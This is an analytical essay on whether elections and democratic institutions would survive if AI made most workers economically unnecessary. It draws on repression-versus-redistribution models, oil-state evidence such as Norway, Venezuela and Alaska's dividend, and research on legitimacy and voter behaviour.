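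Redistribution takes the form of a public service, funded by a tax on all incomes, that workers lose if they revolt. As machines replace labour, wages give workers less reason to stay loyal, so the service has to give them more. If each pound spent on the service is worth £3 to workers, the best tax rate for the owners is 40 per cent when workers receive half of national income, 48 per cent when they receive a tenth and 50 per cent when they receive nothing.

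Repression costs a fixed share of output, however unequal the society is. If that share is 20 per cent, repression takes half of the owners' income when they receive 40 per cent of output, but only a quarter when they receive 80 per cent. So as capital grows, owners find redistribution more expensive and repression easier to afford. A government that represses will also automate more, because it no longer has to protect wages.

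The long-run result depends on how strongly inequality tempts workers to revolt. If the temptation is weak, the government redistributes permanently. If it is moderate, the government redistributes at first and switches to repression when capital reaches a certain level. If it is strong, the government represses workers from the start. Under repression, machines eventually do every task, provided owners save enough for capital to keep growing.

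Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that owners eventually choose repression over redistribution unless the threat of revolt is very weak. Their formulas are even less favourable to redistribution than this suggests. As capital grows without limit, redistribution takes half of the owners' income and still leaves some risk of revolt, so they can expect to keep less than half of output. Redistribution can therefore last only if repression would also leave them with less than half, which means repression would have to cost roughly half of output. (The analysis excludes threats so weak that redistribution could remove them completely.) In the examples they plot to compare the two policies, repression costs between 60 and 80 per cent of output, far more than states normally spend on soldiers and police.

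In an extension of the model, firms can also create new tasks that need people, but the level of threat above which owners prefer repression stays the same. Firms create too few of these tasks because no single firm considers how jobs affect the risk of revolt.

### Starting from a democracy

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a society that starts out as a democracy. Workers are the majority and tax at the highest rate they can enforce, which is limited, for example, because owners can hide capital or move it abroad. The owners can overthrow the government and set up a repressive regime at the same fixed cost as before. They do so once the tax rate exceeds a threshold, which falls as capital grows. In the long run the threshold approaches 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R), where R is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the remaining chance of a successful revolt.

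Suppose that R is 20 per cent and χ is 5 per cent. In the simplest version of the formulas, owners would tolerate taxes of up to about 41 per cent when there is a tenth as much capital as labour. The limit falls to about 29 per cent when the amounts are equal, and eventually to 24 per cent. A democracy that always taxed at 30 per cent would therefore be safe at first but later overthrown. The values of R and χ are invented, so these rates are not estimates.

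A democracy that could never tax above 24 per cent would survive indefinitely. Citizens would keep their elections because they could do little with them against the owners, which is close to a captured democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues leave lobbying and campaign contributions to later work, but note that these could prevent a coup by making democracy less costly for owners.

This model has a delay but hardly any institutional friction. Owners attack democracy as soon as they would gain from it, and the model includes no soldiers who refuse orders or officials who believe in elections. The delay is therefore the time during which owners are content with democracy, and any friction would add to it.

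### The assumptions that matter most

The main result depends on the assumption that the cost of repression is fixed. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that any repression requires trained and willing security forces. That is reasonable, but a government facing angrier people would probably need larger forces. If the cost of repression rose with inequality, as the cost of redistribution does, repression might lose its advantage. AI could have the opposite effect by making surveillance cheaper, a possibility that Acemoglu and colleagues also raise.

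The model also separates the two policies too sharply. In it, a government gains nothing by combining them, yet Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Brazil responded to land protests in the mid-1990s with both. They also report that Mexico repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while the United States compensated coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943, so something other than automation must explain the difference.

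The newer model treats capitalists as a single class whose members act together without difficulty. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, each landowner is tempted to let the others pay for influence. A coup creates the same temptation, and its organisers also risk prison. The newer model's assumption therefore makes a coup look easier than it would be, especially if AI owners were rivals.

The most important assumption for citizen leverage is that a revolt's success depends on how many people join, not on how much work stops. The potential rebels are a small part of the workforce, so production carries on without them and strikes have no force before or after automation. That is why automation makes revolt more likely to succeed here, whereas Garfinkel expected it to make elites safer. Both effects are plausible and could occur together. In the illustration above, suppose automation also made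 the regime harder to bring down, moving the whole range up by 0.4, to between −0.1 and 2.4. The chance of a successful revolt would then be 36 per cent, lower than the 40 per cent before automation, even though workers had more reason to rebel. If the regime became strong enough, owners would have little need to repress anybody or share anything.

### Owners who need customers

Owners might still depend on people as buyers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, leaves out revolt and gives all political power to the owners, whom he calls oligarchs. People in his model buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each owner has a method for mass-producing one good, which requires a staff of skilled workers whom AI can replace. Every firm would save on salaries by using AI, but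 skilled workers spend those salaries on the more luxurious goods, so the makers of those goods could lose their market.

So the owners disagree about taxes. Suppose that every worker earns 10 from unskilled labour, and that each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Without redistribution, workers can buy the first ten goods. The maker of the eighth good already sells to everybody and wants no taxes. The maker of the twelfth good sells nothing unless the state taxes profits to fund a basic income. A rate of 33 per cent is just enough to let workers afford the twelfth good, and its maker would gladly accept that rate because it would keep two thirds of its profit instead of earning none.

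The policy chosen depends on how the owners settle their disagreement. Saint-Paul finds that if a single owner decides, he or she usually prefers AI combined with just enough basic income to preserve the market for the good he or she sells. Restricting AI to save skilled jobs is attractive mainly when the state can't collect enough tax. If owners compete by lobbying, however, the policy that gives them the highest total profit wins. Makers of necessities sell to everybody and can outbid the others. When the tax rate is also open to lobbying, they push redistribution down to zero.

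This suggests that the owners' need for customers is weak protection even while it exists, and it might not survive full automation. The workers in Saint-Paul's model still earn wages from unskilled labour. If those wages were zero, his formula would give zero sales at any tax rate, because a tax on profits raises nothing until somebody has money to spend. He also treats the owners' own purchases as negligible, but owners whose AI systems could make almost anything might produce for themselves and one another, and have no use for a mass market. Even if owners paid a basic income to keep their sales up, this would give them no reason to keep elections, since people can be customers without having a vote.

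### From conditions to years

Models can help identify the conditions under which elections would continue after the economy stops needing workers. They suggest that money's influence in politics, the cost of repression and the tax rate would all matter. They are much less useful for predicting when changes would happen. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, time passes in periods of unspecified length, so a democracy that lasts ten periods might last ten years or ten parliamentary terms.

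Acemoglu and colleagues let capital grow, but the delay before owners turn against democracy then depends on how fast it grows. If capital has to quadruple first, the delay is about 35 years at 4 per cent growth a year and less than 8 years at 20 per cent, and AI might change the growth rate itself. No one has measured the satisfaction people take in a successful revolt, or what it would cost to repress a population with machines. Estimating the delay in years would need evidence from real governments, such as those of oil states.

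## Country data on states that do not live off their citizens

Rentier states come closest to having a government that could do without most people's work. Most of their revenue comes from sources, such as oil, that do not depend on that work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) discusses Hazem Beblawi's stricter definition, in which the money comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state and takes only a few people to earn.

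Most of the research is about whether oil money keeps dictators in power. Countries where citizens could already vote when the money arrived are more relevant to institutional lag, because most rich countries would be in that position if AI replaced their workers.

### How oil income could weaken citizens

Ross, a political scientist, collected several explanations from case studies, mostly of the Middle East. The best known is that a government that sells oil can tax people lightly or not at all, so it has less need to bargain with them. Historians of early modern England and France have traced demands for representation to the crown's attempts to raise taxes, and oil seems to have reversed this process in places. Jill Crystal found that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, foreign aid and money sent home by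 workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and Laurie Brand argued that this increased the pressure for political representation. John Waterbury doubted the tax explanation, writing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

Oil money can also pay for soldiers, police and patronage, such as government jobs for supporters. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s paid for stronger armed forces and a special presidential guard. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent organisations and set up others that served the state. Ruth First saw no consistent policy of this kind in Libya, but thought the state's own businesses left little room for an independent middle class.

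Another explanation concerns education and work rather than government budgets. In most countries, growth has brought more schooling and more skilled jobs, which help people organise and give them bargaining power. Oil can make a country rich without bringing either. An economy based on AI might also grow without giving workers more bargaining power, although its people would start out educated.

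### Oil and autocracies

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He estimated how the score depended on fuel exports as a share of national output five years earlier, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. Fuel exports of about 45 per cent of output, as in Nigeria or Kuwait, lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of farm products did not lower it. Farming takes more workers for the same value of exports, so the difference fits the idea that rulers can ignore people they don't need.

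The evidence on mechanisms was weaker. Countries that relied more on personal and business taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Government consumption accounted for 7 per cent of the effect and military spending for 6. Most of the effect remained unexplained, perhaps partly because the measures were crude. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross allowed taxes two or three years to have an effect instead of one, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting bargain between taxpayers and rulers.

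A bigger problem is that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made these lasting differences their main objection to earlier work. Using records going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for resource income to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they thought eight might fit the theory, while 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear pattern.

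Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. The table gives the chance of a transition to democracy in any one year. "Producers" had oil income of more than $100 a head, and "major producers" more than $500.

| Period | Producers | All others | Major producers | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% | 1.90% | 1.66% |
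| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% | 0.74% | 3.51% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to a dictatorship's chance of becoming democratic, but afterwards it made a large one. A dictatorship with a steady 3.70 per cent chance of becoming democratic each year has a 53 per cent chance of doing so within 20 years, compared with 14 per cent for one with a steady chance of 0.74 per cent a year.

Andersen and Ross think the change happened because oil profits went to different people. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, governments received 50 per cent of the profits in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974. Ross adds in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that national oil companies helped rulers control patronage and keep it secret. Andersen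 and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove the connection without better data on nationalisation.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Andersen and Ross date the change to 1980, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil income ($2,618 a head) lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they date it to 1984, the same rise lowers the score by 4.7 points. Even so, in his literature review *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) sees robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

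Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarises work by Thad Dunning, who found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. His explanation is that a government with oil money has less reason to tax the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections. This gives little reason for optimism about an AI-based economy, where the new income would belong to the people voters wanted to tax.

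Average democracy scores also rose in the oil countries after the mid-1970s, but more slowly than elsewhere. Much of the difference these studies measure is therefore a delay in gaining rights, which is weaker evidence about how easily people lose rights they already have.

### Democracies that received a windfall

In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) studied democracies and autocracies separately. They identified the main commodity export of each of 131 countries and followed its world price from 1962 to 2009. A price rise brings in money that the country did little to earn, and few countries are large enough to influence the price. They used a democracy score that runs from −10 to +10 and counted countries scoring 0 or more as democracies.

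In autocracies, higher prices led to lower scores. Caselli and Tesei cite Kazakhstan as one example. Its president introduced strict rules for political parties in 2002, after oil prices had risen by an average of 27 per cent a year for three years. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year. In democracies, Caselli and Tesei found no significant change, whether the initial score was high or low.

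Less entrenched autocracies reacted most. Caselli and Tesei estimate that, in the long run, a 10 per cent price rise lowers the score by 1.65 points in a country that starts at −2 and by 0.8 points in one that starts at −6. These figures extrapolate from much smaller yearly changes. For the average autocracy, an extra 10 percentage points of annual price growth lowered the next year's score by about 0.04 points.

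For every 100 percentage points of annual price growth, the score fell by 0.33 in autocracies and rose by 0.12 in democracies. The difference is 0.45, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.5 either way, assuming the two estimates are independent. It is therefore not statistically significant, and the two kinds of country might have reacted alike.

Some of the democracies also received no real windfall. The main commodity of the United States in these data is maize, and its price is unlikely to threaten American elections. But the results held when Caselli and Tesei excluded countries where the main commodity was a small part of the economy, even when this removed half the sample.

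A harder problem is that the method would miss slow decline. It compares each country's yearly changes with that country's own average, so a democracy that became slightly less democratic every year would appear normal. The study is therefore better evidence that democracies survive a boom than that they survive fifty years of depending on the income from it.

### When power becomes worth buying

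Caselli and Tesei explain their results with a model in which nobody pays taxes or goes on strike. A government receives income A from natural resources every year. It can enjoy the money or spend some of it on staying in power, for example by buying votes, bribing journalists or jailing opponents. In the model, a government that spends nothing on staying in power is a democracy.

Resource income makes office more valuable, so it eventually becomes worth paying to keep. This happens when A exceeds a threshold:

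A₀ = (1 − β(1 − Ω)) / (βΩδ) − Θ

Here Ω is a challenger's chance of winning when the government plays fair, and β is the value today of one unit of income next year. Θ is the pleasure of holding office, and δ is how effective the spending is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ω is 0.5, β is 0.9 and Θ is 1. If the first unit of spending would cut the challenger's chance from 50 to 30 per cent (δ = 0.5), the government starts spending to stay in power once resource income passes 1.4. If the same unit would cut the chance only to 45 per cent (δ = 0.1), the threshold is 11.2.

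Caselli and Tesei suggest that such spending achieves less where people are not deferential and will resist abuses even if they suffer for it. Independent courts and officials would presumably also help. In the illustration, this kind of resistance makes the threshold eight times as high, but a large enough income would still exceed it. A democracy that survived a modest oil boom might therefore not survive a much larger income from AI, or one of the same size if AI made bribery and surveillance more effective.

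The model also gives a reason to be cautious about the rentier explanation. In El Salvador, coffee prices rose by an average of 41 per cent a year in the three years before the presidential election of 1977. The ruling party rigged the election, and government forces attacked a protest rally, killing as many as fifty people. Coffee takes a lot of labour, so the government still depended on workers. A windfall may lead a government to rig elections and use violence simply by making power more valuable, even when producing the windfall requires many workers.

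### Norway, Botswana and Venezuela

Norway has had parliamentary government since 1884, and women have voted on equal terms with men since 1913. It began producing oil in 1971, and more than fifty years later its elections are as free as they were before. Ross found no discernible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Besides old institutions, another possible reason is that Norway was already rich. Ross's estimates imply that oil does less damage in rich countries. In his example, a country of twenty million people discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. The country loses 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if income is $800 a head, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

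Norway never fully became a rentier state. Fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its output in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait. The government kept its income tax and sales tax and put much of the oil money into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2001, a fiscal rule has limited average spending from the fund to its expected return, first estimated at 4 per cent a year and now at 3. The fund pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget. Much of the rest comes from taxes on an economy in which most adults work.

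So Norwegian institutions protected citizens partly by keeping the state dependent on their taxes. This may be the most useful part of the case and also the hardest to copy. A government can choose to save its oil money and keep taxing wages, but only while people still earn them.

Botswana is a tougher test of young institutions. It became independent in 1966 as one of the world's poorest countries and discovered diamonds the following year. By 1995, its non-fuel mineral exports were worth 35 per cent of output, the highest share on Ross's list. It has held regular elections throughout, and one party won all of them until 2024, when it lost and handed over power. Diamond sales had slumped by then, so it is hard to tell whether voters could have removed the party during a boom.

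In Timor-Leste, independent since 2002, petroleum money has paid for most of the budget, yet several governments have changed through elections. Its record shows that a democracy can survive such income for a while without being old or rich.

Venezuela had elected its governments since 1958. It nationalised oil in 1976, and its elections stayed competitive for decades afterwards. In December 2002, managers and workers at the national oil company joined a strike meant to force out President Hugo Chávez. Output collapsed, but the government dismissed about 18,000 employees and restored much of the production with other staff. By 2017 it had stripped the opposition-led parliament of its powers. Even in an oil state, a fairly small group of skilled workers had leverage, but the government could remove it by replacing them.

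Venezuelan democracy lasted roughly 30 to 40 years after the country nationalised its oil industry. Poverty, falling oil prices in the 1980s and distrust of the old parties all weakened it, so this period should not be treated as the length of the lag. Norway's parliamentary system was 87 years old when the oil arrived, while Venezuela's elections were 18 years old at nationalisation, but the two countries also differed in almost everything else.

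### Pensioners

Pensioners in democracies are another test of whether votes protect people whose work is not needed. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson compared the governments of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, which both wanted to shrink welfare spending, and found that neither achieved a radical reduction overall. People notice losing a benefit and may punish the government for it, whereas the gains to taxpayers are small and widely spread. When Reagan proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against penalising early retirees unfairly.

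Cuts were easier when they were gradual or hard to notice. In 1983, Congress raised the pension age from 65 to 67 but phased in the change over several decades. In 1980, Britain stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings and linked it to prices instead. Over the next thirty years, it fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. This is drift, since pensioners kept the pension and the vote while the pension lost much of its value relative to earnings. Pensioners later regained part of this loss. In every year but one since 2011, the pension has risen at least as fast as both prices and earnings.

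Pensioners have advantages that people displaced by AI might lack. They can say that they have paid for their benefits, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Unemployed people can vote too, but they fared worse than pensioners under Thatcher, whose government abolished the earnings-related part of unemployment benefit in 1982. If AI displaced most of the workforce, however, the unemployed would be a majority, and they might come to resemble pensioners because almost everybody else would have reason to fear joining them.

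But today's pensioners vote alongside people whose work is still needed, and nobody has observed a whole electorate of pensioners.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska comes closer, because it pays residents a share of its resource wealth whether they work or not. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. Since 1982, nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so most Alaskans pay little directly to the state.

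For decades, a formula in Alaska state law set the amount of the dividend, which was $2,072 in 2015. By then, a sharp fall in oil prices had left the state with a budget deficit, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money set aside for the payment. Residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050, a loss of about $4,100 for a family of four.

A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not oblige the state to pay, because the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it. The constitution protects the fund's principal, which politicians can't spend without another amendment, but it does not protect the dividend.

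Voters did respond. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. But the legislature refused to pay that much, and the dividend for 2019 was $1,606. It reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and the payment included money for energy costs. By 2025 it had fallen to $1,000.

Much of the money from the cuts went to schools, health care and other public services, not to a private elite. Alaskans also avoided a new income tax, which would have cost high earners more. Even so, the case illustrates how much a right's survival depends on where it is written down. The rule in the constitution survived the budget crisis, but the rule in an ordinary law gave way after 34 years, through a veto, a court judgment and a series of budget votes, while elections continued normally.

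### Needed but without rights

The Gulf monarchies depend on foreign workers but give them few rights. In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and an even larger share of the workforce, but they can't vote and have little prospect of citizenship. Under the sponsorship system, called kafala, employers traditionally controlled workers' residence permits and could stop them from changing jobs. Qatar relaxed these rules in 2020, though employers still have considerable power over their staff.

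Migrants have so little leverage because a government can deport strikers and recruit replacements abroad. To have leverage, citizens must therefore be useful, able to organise and hard to replace. Workers might lose leverage in the same way if AI could do their jobs adequately, even while firms still preferred to employ people.

Many Gulf citizens hold government jobs, receive subsidies and pay little or no income tax, but can't vote their rulers out. In 2020, when oil prices fell, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax from 5 to 15 per cent and stopped a cost-of-living allowance. Unlike Alaskans after their dividend was cut, Saudi citizens could not sue over the decision or vote for a candidate who promised to reverse it. Even so, Alaskans didn't get the full dividend back.

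Kuwait has had more political competition than its neighbours. Its elected parliament first met in 1963 and could question ministers and block laws. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The parliament had won influence, but the ruling family never depended on it for money.

### How far oil resembles AI

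Iran's shah spent much of his oil wealth on the military, but he still depended on oil workers and conscripts. In late 1978, the workers went on strike and exports almost stopped, while many conscripts deserted. He left the country in January 1979. A government with automated oil fields and reliable autonomous weapons would not have faced either problem. The experience of oil states may therefore understate how secure AI could make a ruler.

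Oil states also need foreign customers, and their income falls when prices do. Lower prices give citizens an occasional chance to gain influence, because a government short of money has to tax people, borrow or cut their benefits. AI income might be steadier, and an economy that could produce most things at home might need foreigners less. But governments can seize oil wells more easily than AI systems whose owners can move them abroad. If the income stayed with private firms, as it did with the foreign oil companies before the 1970s, the government might remain poor and need its citizens' support against the owners.

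The surviving democracies give some reason to think that existing institutions can protect people after a government finds another source of money. Norway has kept its elections for more than fifty years since oil production began, and Botswana has done the same since diamonds were discovered there. But both governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so nobody can tell how much of the protection came from the institutions themselves. No country that had been a democracy for generations has come to live almost entirely on income its citizens did not produce.

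## Surveys and experiments on legitimacy

Researchers can study people's belief in their institutions more directly through surveys and experiments than through the history of oil states. They can ask people what they think of a rule, or observe what people do when following it means giving something up.

Legitimacy can restrain a ruler in four ways. Citizens comply more readily with a ruler they accept, officials and soldiers may refuse orders that break the rules, rivals may treat a broken rule as a signal to act together, and the ruler may personally believe in the rules. These restraints would probably weaken at different rates if a state stopped needing most of its population, because compliance depends on the beliefs of millions of people, while a ruler's scruples depend only on the ruler's own beliefs.

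### What willing compliance is worth

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, is the best-known study of compliance. Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to about half of them again a year later. Those who thought that the police and courts deserved obedience reported breaking fewer everyday laws. This belief mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be punished. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether somebody neutral had listened to them and treated them politely than on whether they had won their case.

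Tyler's evidence covers offences such as speeding and petty theft, and it relies on people's own reports. Experiments have had mixed results. In Queensland, police followed a fairer and more polite script at half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, which improved drivers' opinions of them. A similar trial in Scotland had the opposite result.

Willing compliance is useful to a ruler mainly because it saves on enforcement. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how expensive enforcement was in East Germany. Towards the end of the regime, the secret police had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for about 16 million people, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. AI could do much of this monitoring at a fraction of the cost.

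Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state of 10 million people has to watch 1 per cent of them if they accept its rule and 10 per cent if they don't. If human agents cost £1,000 a year for each person watched, acceptance saves the state £900 million a year. If AI does the same work for £10, acceptance saves only £9 million. The state would still have some reason to want compliance, because a hostile population could sabotage power lines or data centres, but a ruler could respond to that threat with more guards instead of elections.

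### Does public support protect democracy?

While citizens still have votes, they can also defend the rules. In *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, Claassen (2019) tested whether countries where more people support democracy are better at keeping it. He collected 3,765 national results from 1,390 opinion surveys. Because the surveys asked different questions in different years, he used a statistical model to estimate support in each country and year. He then compared support in 135 countries with their democracy scores (0 to 100) the next year, controlling for earlier scores, income and several other factors.

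A one-standard-deviation rise in support raised the score by 0.26 points in the following year. In this model, about 97.8 per cent of any gain carries over from one year to the next. If the higher support lasts, the gains eventually add up to 0.264 / (1 − 0.978), or about 12 points, but only about half of this arrives within 30 years. The total is very sensitive to the carry-over rate, and a rate of 96.8 per cent would reduce it to about 8 points.

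The effect was clearer in democracies, where the long-run gain was 14.8 points. In autocracies the estimate was 4.1 points, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been strongly negative or strongly positive. Satisfaction with how democracy was working made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that democracy benefits from people who support it on principle, even when it performs badly.

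Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, objected that Claassen had treated his estimates of support as exact. When they repeated his tests using the whole range of plausible values for each country and year, support no longer had a statistically significant effect in any of his four main models. Adding about a third more survey data shrank the margins of error but moved the estimates closer to zero. Tai, Hu and Solt (2024) later corrected their data handling, for example by removing nineteen surveys that had sampled too many city dwellers, and reached the same conclusions.

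They also disputed a companion article in which Claassen reported that support for democracy rises when democracy declines. If that were true, public opinion would automatically counteract democratic decline. *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change* (Tai 2024) found that the result depended on small choices about how to code survey answers. In a correction to *In the Mood for Democracy*, Claassen fixed some coding errors and got similar results.

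The critics have shown that the evidence is weak, but they have not ruled out an effect of public support. Random errors in measuring support tend to hide a real effect, and Tai and colleagues accept that support may matter over the long run, though they think elites' decisions better explain short-term changes. Another problem is that the surveys measure whether people like democracy, not what they would give up to keep it.

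### How few voters punish rule-breaking

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, measured how willing voters were to give up democratic principles for a candidate whose party or policies they preferred. In 2018 they showed 1,691 Americans a series of choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in traits such as age, party and policies, and some held an undemocratic position, such as that the governor should ignore court rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

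An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by 11.7 points, from 50 to 38.3 per cent. In contests with realistic combinations of party and policy, the loss was only 3.5 points. About 13.1 per cent of respondents would vote for the other party's candidate if their own party's candidate took such a position. Most respondents had correctly identified the positions as undemocratic a few weeks earlier, so ignorance can't explain the result.

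Graham and Svolik's model suggests why the penalty is so small. Voters prefer the candidate whose policies are closer to their own, but deduct something for undemocratic behaviour. With one policy issue and two democratic candidates, the dividing line between their supporters lies halfway between their positions. If one candidate becomes undemocratic, the line moves towards that candidate by:

d / (2 × a × g)

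Here d is how much voters care about democracy, a is how much they care about policy, and g is the distance between the candidates. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, d is 4 and a is 1. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, the line moves by 1, and the undemocratic candidate loses 10 per cent of all voters. If they stand at 2 and 8, it moves by a third and the loss is 3.3 per cent. Voters care equally about democracy in both cases, but those who prefer the undemocratic candidate's policies give up more on policy by switching when the candidates are further apart.

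Doubling a has the same effect as doubling g. If most people lived on payments from the state, an election might decide their whole income, and they would presumably care more about policy. A candidate who promised higher payments could then violate democratic principles further before losing their votes. This is an inference from Graham and Svolik's model, which they did not apply to automation.

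Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for Congress. One of the main candidates assaulted a journalist on the eve of the election, after many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare those votes with the ones cast on the day. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

Hypothetical choices may exaggerate how much voters punish misconduct. Trevor Incerti combined experiments on corruption and found that corrupt politicians lost about 32 points in surveys but nothing in field experiments with real voters. Surveys that make people weigh honesty against party or policy may be more realistic. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, found that respondents in such studies reliably punish undemocratic behaviour on average, but that this average hides an important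 subset of contests. *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?*, a review of research on Western democracies, concludes that most voters put party loyalty first.

A penalty of 3.5 points defeats a candidate who would otherwise have won 51 per cent of the vote, but not one who would have won 60 per cent. Voters can therefore protect the rules best where parties are evenly matched.

### Officials who can refuse

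Far fewer officials and soldiers than citizens are needed to restrain a ruler. They could still do so in a state that didn't need most of its people, as long as orders passed through some people who could refuse them, as Iranian conscripts did when they deserted in 1978.

The more people an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose that each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal is 87 per cent if the order needs 100 people and about 10 per cent if it needs five. One refusal among five would probably do more damage than one among 100, but a ruler could also choose five people for their loyalty much more easily.

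### Rivals who act together

The political scientist Barry Weingast explained in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) how a rule can restrain a ruler who does not respect it. In his model, the ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can violate one group's rights and stay in power if the other keeps supporting the ruler, but falls if both withdraw their support. Neither group wants to resist alone, so they need to agree in advance on what counts as a violation, and a well-known rule provides that agreement.

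Suppose each of two rivals would lose 3 from a violation and 1 from resisting it, and that resistance succeeds only if both join. If p is the chance that the other will join, resisting saves a rival 3p on average and loses them 1, so it is worthwhile when p is more than a third. Cancelling an election might raise p to 80 per cent because everybody recognises it as a violation, while gradually weakening the courts might leave p at 20 per cent.

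Legitimacy of this kind could survive without mass consent, since the rivals might be a few AI firms or generals. But they would defend the rules that protected them. The barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 gained a good deal from it, but most peasants were unfree and gained little. AI owners might unite to defend property and contracts while letting citizens' voting rights lapse, and a ruler could also buy one of them off. The owners might want elections as a peaceful way to decide who governs, but a small electorate would be enough for that. Britain had contested elections when fewer than one man in eight could vote.

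### Why autocrats hold elections

Many rulers who could rely on force hold elections anyway. In *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), Beatriz Magaloni studied Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which held power from 1929 to 2000. It spent heavily to win by huge margins even when its victory was certain. Magaloni argued that these margins discouraged ambitious politicians from leaving the party to run against it. The party also learned from election results where its supporters lived, so it could reward them.

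Rulers who hold no national elections still claim a right to rule. Saudi kings have used the title Custodian of the Two Holy Mosques since 1986, although oil revenue funds much of their government.

Rulers might have less reason to hold elections if they no longer needed workers. A landslide deters rivals partly because the winner's voters could also strike, protest or fight. If they could no longer do so effectively, a large majority would be much less intimidating. A ruler could also use surveillance instead of a vote to learn who was loyal. A ruler might still want elections to impress foreign governments, but elections held for that reason need not give citizens much control. Mexicans voted regularly for seven decades before they removed the ruling party from the presidency.

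### Rulers who believe in the rules

Perhaps the best reason to expect a long delay is that many people in power, unlike the rulers considered so far, would keep to the rules even if they had nothing to lose by breaking them. They grew up with elections and would think it wrong to cancel one. This norm doesn't depend on the threat of strikes, so it could continue after strikes had stopped being effective.

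In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found evidence that people can bring a norm with them and keep to it where nobody enforces it. They examined parking by United Nations diplomats in New York, where immunity meant that until late 2002 the city could do almost nothing about unpaid tickets. Diplomats from Norway and Sweden had no unpaid tickets, while some missions from more corrupt countries averaged more than 100 per diplomat.

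The same study also supports the opposite view. Many diplomats broke the rules when they faced no penalty, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent once the city began taking away their special number plates. The temptation to park illegally is also much smaller than the temptation to control a country.

For almost 150 years, no American president served more than two terms, although no law prevented it. Parties and voters helped enforce this custom. The Republicans refused to nominate Ulysses Grant for a third term in 1880, and voters rejected Theodore Roosevelt in 1912. But in 1940, with Europe at war, voters elected Franklin Roosevelt to a third term. Americans restored the limit in 1951 by amending the constitution.

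A norm also has to hold for each new leader. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being willing to break it, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the next ten would be. Penalties deter such leaders. Without penalties, the only remaining check is the scruples of their colleagues or successors. Open rule-breaking that goes unpunished may also attract more people who are willing to break norms to politics. How soon they would arrive depends partly on how quickly generations replace one another.

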